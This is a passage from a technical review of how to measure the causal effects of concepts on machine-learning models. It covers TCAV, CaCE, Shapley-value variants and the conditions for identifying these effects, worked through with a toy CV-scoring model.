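TCAV scores look even more exaggerated than ConExp in these tables, mostly because they are on a different scale from the true effects. Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the sign of each derivative. A degree that lowered every CV's score by 0.001 and one that lowered it by 0.4 would both get a TCAV score of 0. A TCAV score of 1.00 means that the derivative is positive for every input, which is compatible with an effect of any size, so it does not overestimate a true effect of 0.58.

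The neutral value also differs. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), it is 0.5, the score that a random direction should get. Goyal and colleagues report a TCAV score of zero for the importance of colour on a balanced set of bars, and they treat this as correct. On the original scale, a zero would mean that the concept lowers the logit for every input, and their Colored-MNIST scores of 0.12 to 0.16 would mean that colour mostly pushes the output down. Goyal and colleagues seem to have converted the scores, but they do not describe how.

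The 90/10 bars are the most damaging case. The network gives the same prediction whether a bar is red or green, yet TCAV gives colour the highest possible score. The 98/2 network's output moves by 0.47 when the bar changes colour, but TCAV gives colour a slightly lower score there. Someone who used TCAV to decide which network needs retraining would pick the wrong one.

Goyal and colleagues write that TCAV is "probably" fooled by the correlation between colour and class. Another possible explanation is that TCAV measures changes in the logit, while their CaCE measures changes in the probability. If the logit for "horizontal" is 12 for a red bar and 9 for a green one, the probabilities are 0.99999 and 0.99988. The CaCE rounds to zero, yet a TCAV score of 1.0 would be correct, because red raises the logit. We cannot tell from the published figures which explanation is right. In either case,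 the score misleads anyone who wants to know whether the predictions depend on colour.

### A mixed direction or a biased model

A high TCAV score for a confounded concept can have two causes that call for different responses. The concept vector may also encode a correlated concept that the network uses for good reasons, in which case the explanation is wrong. Or the network may have learned to rely on the tested concept itself, in which case the score reflects a real problem with the network.

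Linear classifiers very easily learn to use features that are correlated with the concept they are trained to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment in which a linear classifier was trained to detect a concept in a network's internal representation that did not contain it. When the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, the classifier's accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Accuracy rose as the correlation between the concept and the task grew, because the classifier used the task's features instead.

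Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested the same weakness on 148 ordinary objects with ResNet50, a widely used image network. For each object, such as a car, they trained a linear classifier in the usual way and collected 50 pictures without a car that it misclassified as containing one. They then trained a second classifier with these mistakes as its "car" examples, so its training pictures contained no cars. On new photographs, the second classifier recognised the objects with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the first. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. For sink and toilet, which share a setting, it was 0.44. Images generated to strongly activate the first classifier's car direction also contained road and vegetation.

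*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows how correlated concepts affect TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images of simple shapes, with striped triangles as one of the classes. When all colours were equally common for all shapes, only "striped" and "triangle" got high scores for that class. In a second version of the data, only triangles could be red, though they also came in other colours, and "red" got a high score too. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, from which Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably doesn't use redness. Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle, but red could still add a little to the logit. Detecting that would require recolouring the triangles and comparing the outputs.

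Networks that have really learned the correlate are also easy to find. In the 99/1 bars, recolouring the bar moves the output by 0.58. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a similar case for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then computes the class from them. On images of simple shapes with a misleading colour, changing the colour had a CaCE of 0.17, compared with 0.02 for a version of the model that also learns to generate counterfactuals. Goyal and colleagues found that the link between colour and digit affected their larger digit classifiers more than a small network.

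TCAV has done well when networks really differed in what they relied on. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each one. The captions were always right for one network and wrong at different rates for the other three. To find out what each network relied on, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV scored the picture higher than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions in training, and so did the TCAV score of the picture. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence an output, were much less useful. When 50 people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

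It probably helped that the examples for the concept "caption" were pictures in which the researchers had randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. These examples therefore contained no recognisable cabs or cucumbers that could influence the caption direction, even though captions and objects went together in the training data. Goyal and colleagues do not say which images they used to find the direction for colour. If these had the same bias as the training data, a better choice of examples might have lowered the score of 1.00.

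### Repairs since 2019

One repair is to restrict which examples are used to learn the concept vector. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the examples with and without the concept should usually all come from the same class, or the vector will combine the concept with the features of the class. This means learning "red" from horizontal bars only, or using only CVs with a senior title. In the CV case, the title unit is then constant, the direction becomes (0, 1), and the derivative is −0.1, as it should be. This is back-door adjustment done by choosing examples, so it also requires the analyst to know the confounder and have enough examples of the rare combinations, such as green horizontal bars. The vector will still mix two concepts that occur together within a class.

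Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust the concept vectors after training, optimising many at once and penalising every pair that is not orthogonal. On CelebA, with 40 concepts, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 rounds of optimisation, and on average they separated inputs with and without the concept nearly as well as before. Separation fell most for "young" and improved for "pale skin". A very heavy penalty made the vectors orthogonal but useless.

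In one test, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the pictures of blonde people and to 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box that often appeared with the timestamp. The classifier learned to use the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations made the classifier much less accurate on clean pictures, because this also removed other concepts. Removing the orthogonal direction made it accurate on pictures with and without timestamps. These tests concern editing the activations, and the main experiments do not include TCAV scores.

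Making concept directions orthogonal helps only if the network stores the concepts orthogonally. In the CV layer, the difference in average activations gives the direction (0.4, 1) for the degree and (1, 0.4) for the title. Turning both by the same amount until they are orthogonal gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is correct because each concept has its own unit. In a layer where a degree raises both units, the same procedure would turn a correct direction into a wrong one. Concept Whitening, one of the methods in *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), avoids this problem by building the separation into the network, so it explains the modified network rather than the original.

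Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used outlines of the object to train the linear classifier to respond in the part of the picture where the object is, which reduced the influence of roads and grass. They also tried giving a feature the same weight wherever it appears. They computed TCAV scores of "dog" for all 1,000 classes of ResNet50. With every method, a step towards "dog" raised the output about 70 per cent of the time for dog breeds and about 50 per cent of the time for most other classes. Equal weights across positions reduced the peaks for related classes such as primates. However, in several late layers the dog breeds did not stand out at all. Nicolson and colleagues also found that a concept can appear to raise the output in one layer and lower it in another, and they recommend checking more than one layer.

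Other proposals change how TCAV turns derivatives into a score. When many derivatives are close to zero, tiny changes in the concept vector flip their signs, so the score can remain unstable however many random examples the analyst uses. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing count of positive derivatives with a smooth function, and one version gives a calibrated probability that the concept has a positive influence. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses the average size of the derivatives instead of the share that are positive, which brings the score closer to an effect size.

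Neither change removes confounding. If the degree's direction is the difference in average activations, (0.4, 1), not rescaled to unit length, the average derivative is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.10, which is exactly ConExp. Whenever the step from the chosen layer to the score is linear, the magnitude version of TCAV with this direction equals the plain difference in average scores.

It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked, since few datasets come with a known effect. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses correlations in CelebA as an approximate ground truth. Few blonde people in the data wear neckties, so a network that predicts hair colour may learn to use neckties as a shortcut, and the necktie should get a low TCAV score for the class "blonde". That is reasonable if the network has learned the shortcut. If it ignores neckties, however, a score that follows the correlation would do better on this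 test than one that correctly stays near 0.5.

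## Effects on the model and effects in the world

A concept can change a model's score, and it can also change the outcome that the model is meant to predict. Suppose the CV model learned from past applications, each marked with whether a recruiter invited the applicant, and let Y = 1 stand for an invitation. A postgraduate degree then has two average effects:

effect on the model = E[f(X) | do(D = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(D = 0)]

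effect in the world = E[Y | do(D = 1)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)]

X is the CV. Both lines have the same treatment and differ only in the outcome. The CaCE is the effect on the model.

The effect on the model is easier to study in one respect, because the analyst can rerun f and the degree can influence the score only through the text of the CV. A recruiter decides on an application once, and may also learn of the degree from an online profile or a former colleague. Estimating the effect on invitations therefore requires accounting for all these routes, as well as other differences between applicants with and without the degree.

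Measuring a degree's effect on the model is in one respect no easier than measuring its effect in the world, because both depend on the CV the applicant would have sent without the degree, which no one can observe. Deleting the line "MSc, 2019" leaves a gap in the dates that a real applicant would have filled with something.

### Symptoms and diseases

A model can respond strongly to a concept that has no effect on the real outcome. In one of the datasets that Toker and colleagues built, a model must classify medical forum posts as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. In the equations behind the posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the disease. The researchers changed whether a post's author was sensitive to light, rewrote the post accordingly and ran the classifiers again. On average, the absolute changes in GPT-4o's class probabilities added up to 0.879,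 out of a maximum of 2.

GPT-4o's prediction should depend on sensitivity to light, because that is a symptom of migraine. But in these equations, changing a symptom does not change the disease, so the effect in the world is zero. Someone who mistook 0.879 for an effect on migraine itself might wrongly conclude that reducing sensitivity to light would cure it.

### Accurate models with the wrong effects

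A model can predict invitations well without having learned what makes recruiters invite people. Suppose that recruiters pay no attention to degrees. An applicant's chance of being invited is 18 per cent, plus 50 percentage points for a senior title and 20 points for phoning the hiring manager beforehand. The phone call does not appear on the CV. At every job title, 60 per cent of applicants without a degree phoned, compared with 10 per cent of those with one.

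Without a degree or a senior title, the invitation rate is 18 + 0.6 × 20 = 30 per cent. With a degree and no senior title, it is 18 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 per cent. A senior title adds 50 percentage points to each rate. The CV model, f = 0.3 + 0.5S − 0.1D, gives exactly these rates as its scores, so no model that uses only the title and the degree could predict better. Yet the degree's effect on the score is −0.10, while its effect on invitations is zero. Leaving the degree off the CV therefore raises an applicant's score from the model but doesn't change their chance of being invited by a recruiter.

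Two models can also have the same accuracy but different concept effects. Suppose every applicant in the company's records has either both a senior title and a degree or neither. The models 0.3 + 0.5S and 0.3 + 0.5D then give the same score to every CV on record, so they are equally accurate on any test set drawn from those records. But the effect of a degree is 0 in the first model and +0.50 in the second.

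### When the two effects agree

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence between two formulas. A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Friedman introduced, shows how a model's average output varies with one of its inputs. For the degree, the analyst sets D to 1 in every record, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the scores, then does the same with D set to 0:

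PD(a) = Σ_l f(a, l) · P(L = l)

Here l stands for the values of the other inputs. The back-door adjustment formula has the same form, with E[Y | A = a, L = l] in place of f(a, l). If the model has learned these conditional averages correctly and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion, the plot shows the effect in the world as well as the effect on the model.

Zhao and Hastie ask for three things before anyone reads a plot causally: good predictive performance, domain knowledge in the form of a causal diagram, and suitable visualisation tools. The phone call is a confounder missing from the inputs, which shows why the diagram matters. In the forum posts, the outcome itself causes the symptoms, and adjusting for other inputs can't correct for that. When degrees and titles always go together, the records contain no applicant with a degree and no title, so nothing in them determines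 what f(a, l) should be for such a person.

### Restaurant ratings by human readers

CEBaB, the set of restaurant reviews with edited counterparts, makes it possible to compare the two effects on the same texts. Five crowdworkers gave each review a star rating, and Abraham and colleagues used the majority rating. The label-based effect is the average difference between the ratings of a review and its edited version across all such pairs, and it involves no model. The table compares it with the effect on BERT for a change from negative to positive. In the binary version of the labels, a review is either positive or negative.

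| Concept | Human labels, binary | Human labels, stars | BERT's predictions, stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.77 | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Better food turns a negative verdict into a positive one in most cases. Less noise is worth 0.72 stars but rarely changes the verdict.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The ranking of the concepts is the same, and for food and noise the figures nearly coincide. But the effect on BERT's prediction is 45 per cent too large for service and 37 per cent too large for ambiance. Some effects are too small. When criticism of the food disappears from a review, readers raise their rating by 1.37 stars, while BERT raises its prediction by only 1.00. BERT's training set contained only one text from each group of edited versions,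 so the model could not learn an effect by comparing two versions of the same review. It had to infer the effects from reviews that differed in many ways at once.

In CEBaB, the "real-world" effect is the effect of what a review conveys on its readers, because the labels come from people who read the review rather than from the diner. The concepts can therefore affect the rating only through the text, as they do for BERT. The diner's own rating might also depend on things the review may not mention, such as the bill or the company. The effect of a good meal on a diner could be larger or smaller than the effect CEBaB measures.

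### Five models and a simulated workplace

Toker and colleagues generated data in which the effects on the outcome follow from equations they wrote. One dataset consists of interviews with nurses, and the outcome is whether the nurse experiences no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The researchers measured the total change in each model's class probabilities when a concept changed, and averaged this over interviews and changes. They computed the corresponding figure for the true outcome by simulation.

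The researchers fine-tuned the language models DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5, meaning they trained them further on about 1,500 of the generated texts. They used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o zero-shot, giving them only instructions.

| Concept | True effect | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.271 | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 |
| Department | 1.232 | 0.595 | 0.569 | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 |
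| Age | 1.154 | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 |
| Tenure | 0.613 | 0.525 | 0.307 | 0.597 | 0.211 | 0.256 |
| Licence | 0.572 | 0.595 | 0.452 | 0.656 | 0.211 | 0.279 |
| Seniority | 0.560 | 0.831 | 0.645 | 0.713 | 0.208 | 0.413 |
| Race | 0.484 | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 |

Qwen-2.5 comes close to the true effect for most concepts. This makes sense because the dataset nearly meets the conditions under which a concept's effect on the model matches its effect in the world. Apart from random noise, the outcome depends only on seven concepts. Each interview covers all seven, and the outcome does not cause any of them. Training a model to predict the outcome from these texts therefore pushes it towards the equation that produced the outcome.

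Fine-tuning did not always bring a model's effects close to the true ones, though. DeBERTa and Qwen-2.5 were almost equally accurate, at 73.75 and 73.42 per cent, yet a change of department had more than twice the effect on Qwen-2.5. In a dataset of personal statements from job applicants, T5 was the most accurate of the three at 70 per cent and Qwen-2.5 the least at 49 per cent. But the true effect of work experience was 0.866, and the effect on Qwen-2.5 was 0.756, compared with 0.168 on T5. For education, DeBERTa came closest to the true effect. Toker and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone is not enough.

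The scores also don't show the direction of an effect. In the equations for the nurses, men face more violence than women. A model that predicted the reverse could still get a score of 1.27 for gender.

Zero-shot models received no data from the equations that define the true effects, so there is no reason to expect them to match those effects. Toker and colleagues do not claim that the equations describe real hospitals. Age has an effect of 0.300 on GPT-4o's predictions, compared with a true effect of 1.154. This difference shows that GPT-4o departs from an invented rule, but not whether it is wrong about real nurses.

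Toker and colleagues believe that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o score low for race, gender and age because of deliberate choices in post-training, when developers shape how a language model answers. The table supports this conjecture only in part. Llama-3.1 scores between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, so its low scores are not specific to demographics. Perhaps it gives nearly the same answer whatever the interview contains. GPT-4o's scores for tenure and licence are as low as its score for age, and its score for race is the highest of all five models.

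The high score for race does not refute the conjecture either. In the equations, race and gender influence which department a nurse works in, so changing the race in a counterfactual interview often changes the department too. GPT-4o responds strongly to departments, which could account for much of its score of 0.724. One could test the conjecture by running a language model, before and after post-training, on pairs of interviews that differ only in race. Both zero-shot models date from 2024, and the result might differ for newer ones.

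### The dispute over Shapley values

A similar confusion between model and world has run through the literature on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Inputs "join" one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the expected output when its value becomes known. The Shapley value φ of an input is its average credit over all M! orders in which the M inputs can join:

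φ_i = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

S_R is the set of inputs added before input i in the order R, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The dispute is about how to average over the unknown inputs. The observational version uses E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which averages over their distribution given the known inputs. The interventional version uses E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], which leaves the distribution of the unknown inputs unchanged.

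The original CV model gives an applicant with both a degree and a senior title a score of 0.7. The average score is 0.5, so there are 0.2 points to divide between the degree and the title. In the observational version, learning about the degree first raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.55, because degree holders tend to have senior titles. Learning about it after the title lowers the expected score from 0.73 to 0.70. The degree's Shapley value is the average of +0.05 and −0.03, which is +0.01. In the interventional version, the degree lowers the expected score by 0.05 in either order, so its value is −0.05.

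Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version is right. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Only the numbers cause the output, which is "not a property of the external world". The analyst can therefore change one number and leave the others alone, without knowing how the real properties influence each other. Their simplest example is a model that returns its first input and ignores the second, on data where the two are always equal. The observational version still gives half the credit to the ignored input.

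Critics of the interventional version object that it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) accept both objections and argue that the choice depends on the purpose, because interventional values are "true to the model" and observational values are "true to the data".

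For the first purpose, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They then lowered each applicant's predicted risk by setting inputs to their averages one after another, starting with the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the inputs by interventional Shapley values. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because that ranking puts first the input whose change moves the output most. The test also measures only predicted risk, and an applicant who lowers it is not necessarily more likely to repay.

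For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that gives most inputs a weight of zero and tends to keep only some members of a group of correlated genes. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because observational values also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. Interventional values did better on an Elastic Net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated inputs, than on the Lasso. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the observational values took six hours of preparation.

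Spreading credit is a sensible way to choose genes for further tests, but it doesn't estimate any gene's effect on the drug response. A gene with no effect gets credit if its activity follows that of a gene that has one. Similarly, Chen and colleagues trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The observational version gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect models that rely on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic their developers left out.

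Advice on whether to use interventional or observational values varies. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends interventional values for sparse models and observational ones for highly correlated inputs. But the Lasso in the gene test was both sparse and trained on correlated inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

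*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another version, in which setting one input also changes the inputs that it influences in the world. The result then depends on why degrees and senior titles go together. For the applicant with both, the 0.2 points divide as follows:

| Version | Degree | Senior title |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Observational | +0.01 | +0.19 |
| Causal, if degrees lead to senior titles | 0.00 | +0.20 |
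| Causal, if senior titles lead to degrees | −0.04 | +0.24 |
| Causal, if age leads to both | −0.05 | +0.25 |

If age explains the link, the causal and interventional versions agree, because changing a degree doesn't change anyone's age or job title. If degrees lead to senior titles, the benefit of the title offsets the direct penalty for the degree. *Causal Dependence Plots*, by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, extends partial dependence plots in the same way, so that a plot can include the changes that one input causes in others. In both cases the outcome is still the model's prediction, but the analyst needs a causal account of the applicants, which Janzing and colleagues' version doesn't require, as well as access to the model.

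## What must hold for a concept effect to be identified

Analysts who can't run a model on counterfactual inputs have to work from records of inputs, their concept labels and the model's scores. A concept effect is identified if these records, together with the analyst's assumptions, are compatible with only one value of the effect. If several values fit, collecting more records of the same kind won't show which is correct.

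### The adjusted difference

In the first CV model, an analyst can recover the degree's effect from the four rows of the table. Among CVs with a senior title, those with a degree score 0.7 and those without one score 0.8. Among CVs without a senior title, the scores are 0.2 and 0.3. Each group makes up half of all CVs, so the average difference is −0.10, which is the CaCE. The general estimator is

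adjusted difference = Σ_l (n_l/n) [f̄(C = 1, L = l) − f̄(C = 0, L = l)]

L is the set of recorded concepts that the analyst holds fixed, n is the number of inputs, n_l is the number with L = l, and f̄ is the average score of the inputs described in the brackets. The formula is back-door adjustment applied to a sample, with the model's score as the outcome.

To see when it works, write I(1) for the input that would have arisen with the concept present. Then

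E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] = Σ_l E[f(I(1)) | L = l] · P(L = l)

= Σ_l E[f(I(1)) | C = 1, L = l] · P(L = l)

= Σ_l E[f(I) | C = 1, L = l] · P(L = l)

The second line assumes ignorability, meaning that among inputs with the same L, those that have the concept are typical of the group. The third line assumes consistency, meaning that if an input already has the concept, I(1) is that input. The averages exist only if every group contains inputs with and without the concept (overlap), and they are correct only if the labels for C and L are correct.

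### Which change counts as adding the concept

Consistency can fail if "adding the concept" can mean several things. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery. A patient may do well with one surgeon and badly with another, so there is no single outcome "under surgery". They write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment a in version k. If Y(a, k) is the same for every k, the versions don't matter for that outcome, though they may matter for another.

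A concept in text nearly always has several versions, because a text can be edited in different ways to change it. To present a job applicant as a woman, someone might change the first name, the pronouns in a reference, or part of the career history. Suppose a woman's first name lowers a model's score by 0.01, and a woman's first name together with a career break for childcare lowers it by 0.11. If 20 per cent of women's CVs mention such a break, the average effect is 0.8 × (−0.01) + 0.2 × (−0.11) = −0.03. Swapping only first names would give an estimate of −0.01.

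VanderWeele and Hernán define an overall effect in which each patient gets the version they would have received under the treatment. Goyal and colleagues' equation I = g(C₀, …, C_k, ε_I) does the same for images, since ε_I determines how the concept appears in each one. The analyst doesn't need to choose one version or know which version each unit received, but L must include anything that influences both the treatment and its version, even if it has no other influence on the outcome.

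For example, suppose half of the applicants work in finance, where 80 per cent list a degree, always an MBA. The other half work in engineering, where 20 per cent list one, always an MSc. A model gives every CV a score of 0.5, subtracts 0.2 for an MBA and leaves the score unchanged for an MSc. The average effect of listing the degree usual in each applicant's field is −0.10 across all applicants. But 80 per cent of the CVs with a degree list an MBA, so the difference in mean score between CVs with and without a degree is −0.16. Comparing CVs within each field and averaging the two results gives −0.10. The −0.16 is the average effect for the CVs that already list a degree.

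A concept label usually comes after the version of the concept it covers. For example, applicants earn an MBA or an MSc, and an annotator later marks both as "degree". VanderWeele and Hernán analyse this case too, with loneliness as their example. In a study of 229 older adults, they split a loneliness scale, which runs from 20 to 80, at a score of 35. After adjusting for earlier symptoms and other characteristics, they found that people above the cut later scored 2.44 points higher than the rest on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85).

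If there is no unmeasured confounding, that number corresponds to the effect in a hypothetical experiment. Within each group of similar people, researchers would assign some participants a level of loneliness drawn at random from the levels found above 35, and others a level drawn at random from those found below it. VanderWeele and Hernán concede that nobody could run this experiment. They add that researchers who don't know what the underlying treatment is can hardly tell whether they have adjusted for all its confounders. This is a serious problem for a label such as "professional tone", which annotators can apply consistently without being able to list the features that led them to apply it.

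Epidemiologists disagree about how precise a causal claim must be. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, asks for details until the claim has no meaningful vagueness left, since a mouthful of fresh water is harmless unless it comes from a contaminated pump. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects this demand. He argues that do(obesity = x) describes a minimal change that sets a person's obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, whether or not diet or exercise could do so. He compares obesity to tyre pressure, whose effect on the ride people sensibly discuss even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas.

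Pearl's defence works less well for text. The body responds to fat however the person gained it, so it makes sense to separate the state from its causes. A classifier responds to words, and a CV contains no gender separate from the name, pronouns and history that convey it. "Make the applicant a woman" resembles "paint the wall red or blue", which Pearl treats as incompletely specified. He says such an instruction yields a range of values unless further assumptions are added.

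An analyst can test whether the versions matter to the classifier by writing one CV in five ways and comparing the scores.

### Concepts that exclude each other

If a photograph shows midday and the analyst sets "midnight" to 1, Goyal and colleagues' equation for the image has both concepts set to 1, but no photograph can show both.

Merging the two into one concept, time of day, solves this, just as CEBaB treats praise, criticism and silence about the food as three values of one concept. But "not midnight" then covers several times of day. A classifier may respond strongly to the change from midnight to midday and hardly at all to the change from midnight to dusk, so the analyst has to say which two times the effect compares.

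One concept can also imply another. A doctorate normally presupposes a first degree, so few readers would find a CV credible if the first degree were removed and the doctorate kept. Using a single concept, "highest degree", avoids that combination. Other pairs of concepts are only rare together, such as a job as chief executive and an age of 22. Changing one while keeping the other fixed still has a clear meaning, but the records may contain too few examples to show the effect.

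### Concepts that nobody recorded

Ignorability fails if an unrecorded concept influences the score and is more common among inputs with the concept of interest. Let U be the unrecorded concept, and suppose that it changes every score by γ, while the concept of interest changes every score by τ. Within a group with L = l,

average score with C = 1 minus average score with C = 0 = τ + γ [P(U = 1 | C = 1, L = l) − P(U = 1 | C = 0, L = l)]

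Averaging over the groups gives

adjusted difference = τ + γδ

where δ is the average gap in how common U is. If nobody records senior titles in the CVs, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.4, so the bias is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. This is the baseline difference that turned the degree's effect of −0.10 into a ConExp of +0.10.

The analyst doesn't have to record every concept the model uses. If age explains why degrees and senior titles go together, the two are independent within each age group, so adjusting for age alone gives −0.10.

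Sensitivity analysis turns the bias formula around and works out how strong an unrecorded concept would have to be to overturn a finding. To reverse the sign of an estimate of 0.10, γδ must exceed 0.10:

| Gap in how common the unrecorded concept is (δ) | Effect on the score needed for a reversal (γ) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 2.0 (impossible) |
| 0.10 | more than 1.0 (impossible) |
| 0.20 | more than 0.50 |
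| 0.40 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.80 | more than 0.125 |

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no concept can change them by more than 1. The biases from several weak concepts add up, so together they can produce a larger bias than any could alone, although biases with opposite signs cancel.

In medicine, both γ and δ are usually guesses. With a classifier, the analyst can measure both for any concept that someone suspects, but not for concepts that nobody has thought of. They can find γ by adding an employee referral to a few hundred CVs and running the model again, and δ by labelling referrals in a few hundred CVs with and without degrees.

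Even without any assumption about confounding, the records limit how large the effect can be. Half of the CVs list a degree, and their average score is 0.55. If the other half listed one too, their average could be anything from 0 to 1, so E[f | do(D = 1)] lies between 0.275 and 0.775. The same reasoning puts E[f | do(D = 0)] between 0.225 and 0.725, and the effect between −0.45 and +0.55. Such bounds on the effect are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. For scores between 0 and 1, they are always one unit wide and always include zero, so they cannot show whether the effect is positive or negative.

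Similar estimates across training runs don't show that the data determine the effect. In *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026), researchers trained several kinds of image generator on confounded pictures of faces, five times each. Being young was the treatment, heavy makeup was the outcome, and a label for attractiveness was the hidden confounder. Two kinds of generator each gave similar estimates across their five runs, but they disagreed with each other. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few hidden numbers and redraws it from them, estimated almost the same outcome for both values of the treatment, while a generator built on a causal model found a difference.

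### Tests for hidden confounding

Goyal and colleagues say that no statistical test can confirm the absence of hidden confounding. They offer two checks that can suggest an estimate is badly wrong but can't prove it right. Both use coloured digits. In the first, the concept is the digit itself, which should have a large effect on a digit classifier, and the measured effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. In the second, they gave each image a meaningless extra concept with probability 0.5. Its effect should be zero, and they measured 0.003.

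The meaningless concept is a weak check on confounding because the researchers assigned it at random, so it has no confounders. A better control would share the suspected confounders of the real concept. Suppose that, in the CV example, a two-column layout is as common as a degree in each age group and independent of everything else within the group, and that the model ignores it. Its plain difference would still be +0.175, because older applicants use the layout more and also have more senior titles. An analyst who knows that the layout has no effect would see from this difference that the adjustment is missing something.

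Karlsson and Krijthe, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, propose another test, which uses data from several sources and can reject the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Suppose a company has branches in many countries. How applicants come to list degrees and how scores depend on what they list are separate mechanisms, which should vary independently from branch to branch. An unrecorded confounder can make them appear to vary together. If the test finds no such dependence, the assumption may still be false.

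### Combinations that never occur

Overlap requires that 0 < P(C = 1 | L = l) < 1 for every l. Suppose every CV with a degree also has a senior title, and the CVs without a degree are as before. The records then contain three kinds of CV:

| Postgraduate degree | Senior title | Share of all CVs | Score in the first CV model | Score in the second CV model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
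| no | yes | 15% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| yes | yes | 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| yes | no | 0% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two models give identical scores to every CV on record and differ only on the combination of degree and title that doesn't occur. Yet the CaCE of the degree is −0.10 in the first model and 0.65 × (−0.10) + 0.35 × 0.20 = +0.005 in the second. A linear regression of the scores on the two concepts gives −0.10 for both models, because it assumes that a degree has the same effect with and without a senior title.

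The analyst can still say that a degree lowers the score by 0.10 among the 65 per cent of CVs with a senior title. For the other 35 per cent, a CV without a degree scores 0.3, so adding a degree could change the score by −0.3 to +0.7. The average effect over all CVs therefore lies between −0.17 and +0.18.

Overlap is easier to check than ignorability, because the analyst only has to count the examples in each group. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of concepts. CelebA has 40 labelled concepts, so studying one while holding the other 39 fixed divides some 200,000 images among about 550 billion groups, nearly all of them empty. Recording more concepts therefore makes ignorability more plausible but overlap less plausible. Adjusting for the whole text leaves no overlap, because the text determines whether a degree is mentioned.

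When the data lack CVs that list a degree and no senior title, analysts usually fit a regression and trust its extrapolations, or adjust only for the concepts likely to matter. With a classifier, they can also write such CVs and run the model on them.

### Mistakes in the labels

The consequences of mislabeling a concept depend on whether it is the treatment or a confounder. The table shows the adjusted difference for the degree in the first CV model when one label is wrong at random in a given share of CVs and the other is always right.

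| Accuracy of the imperfect label | Errors in the degree label | Errors in the senior-title label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 95% | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| 90% | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| 85% | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| 80% | −0.05 | +0.04 |

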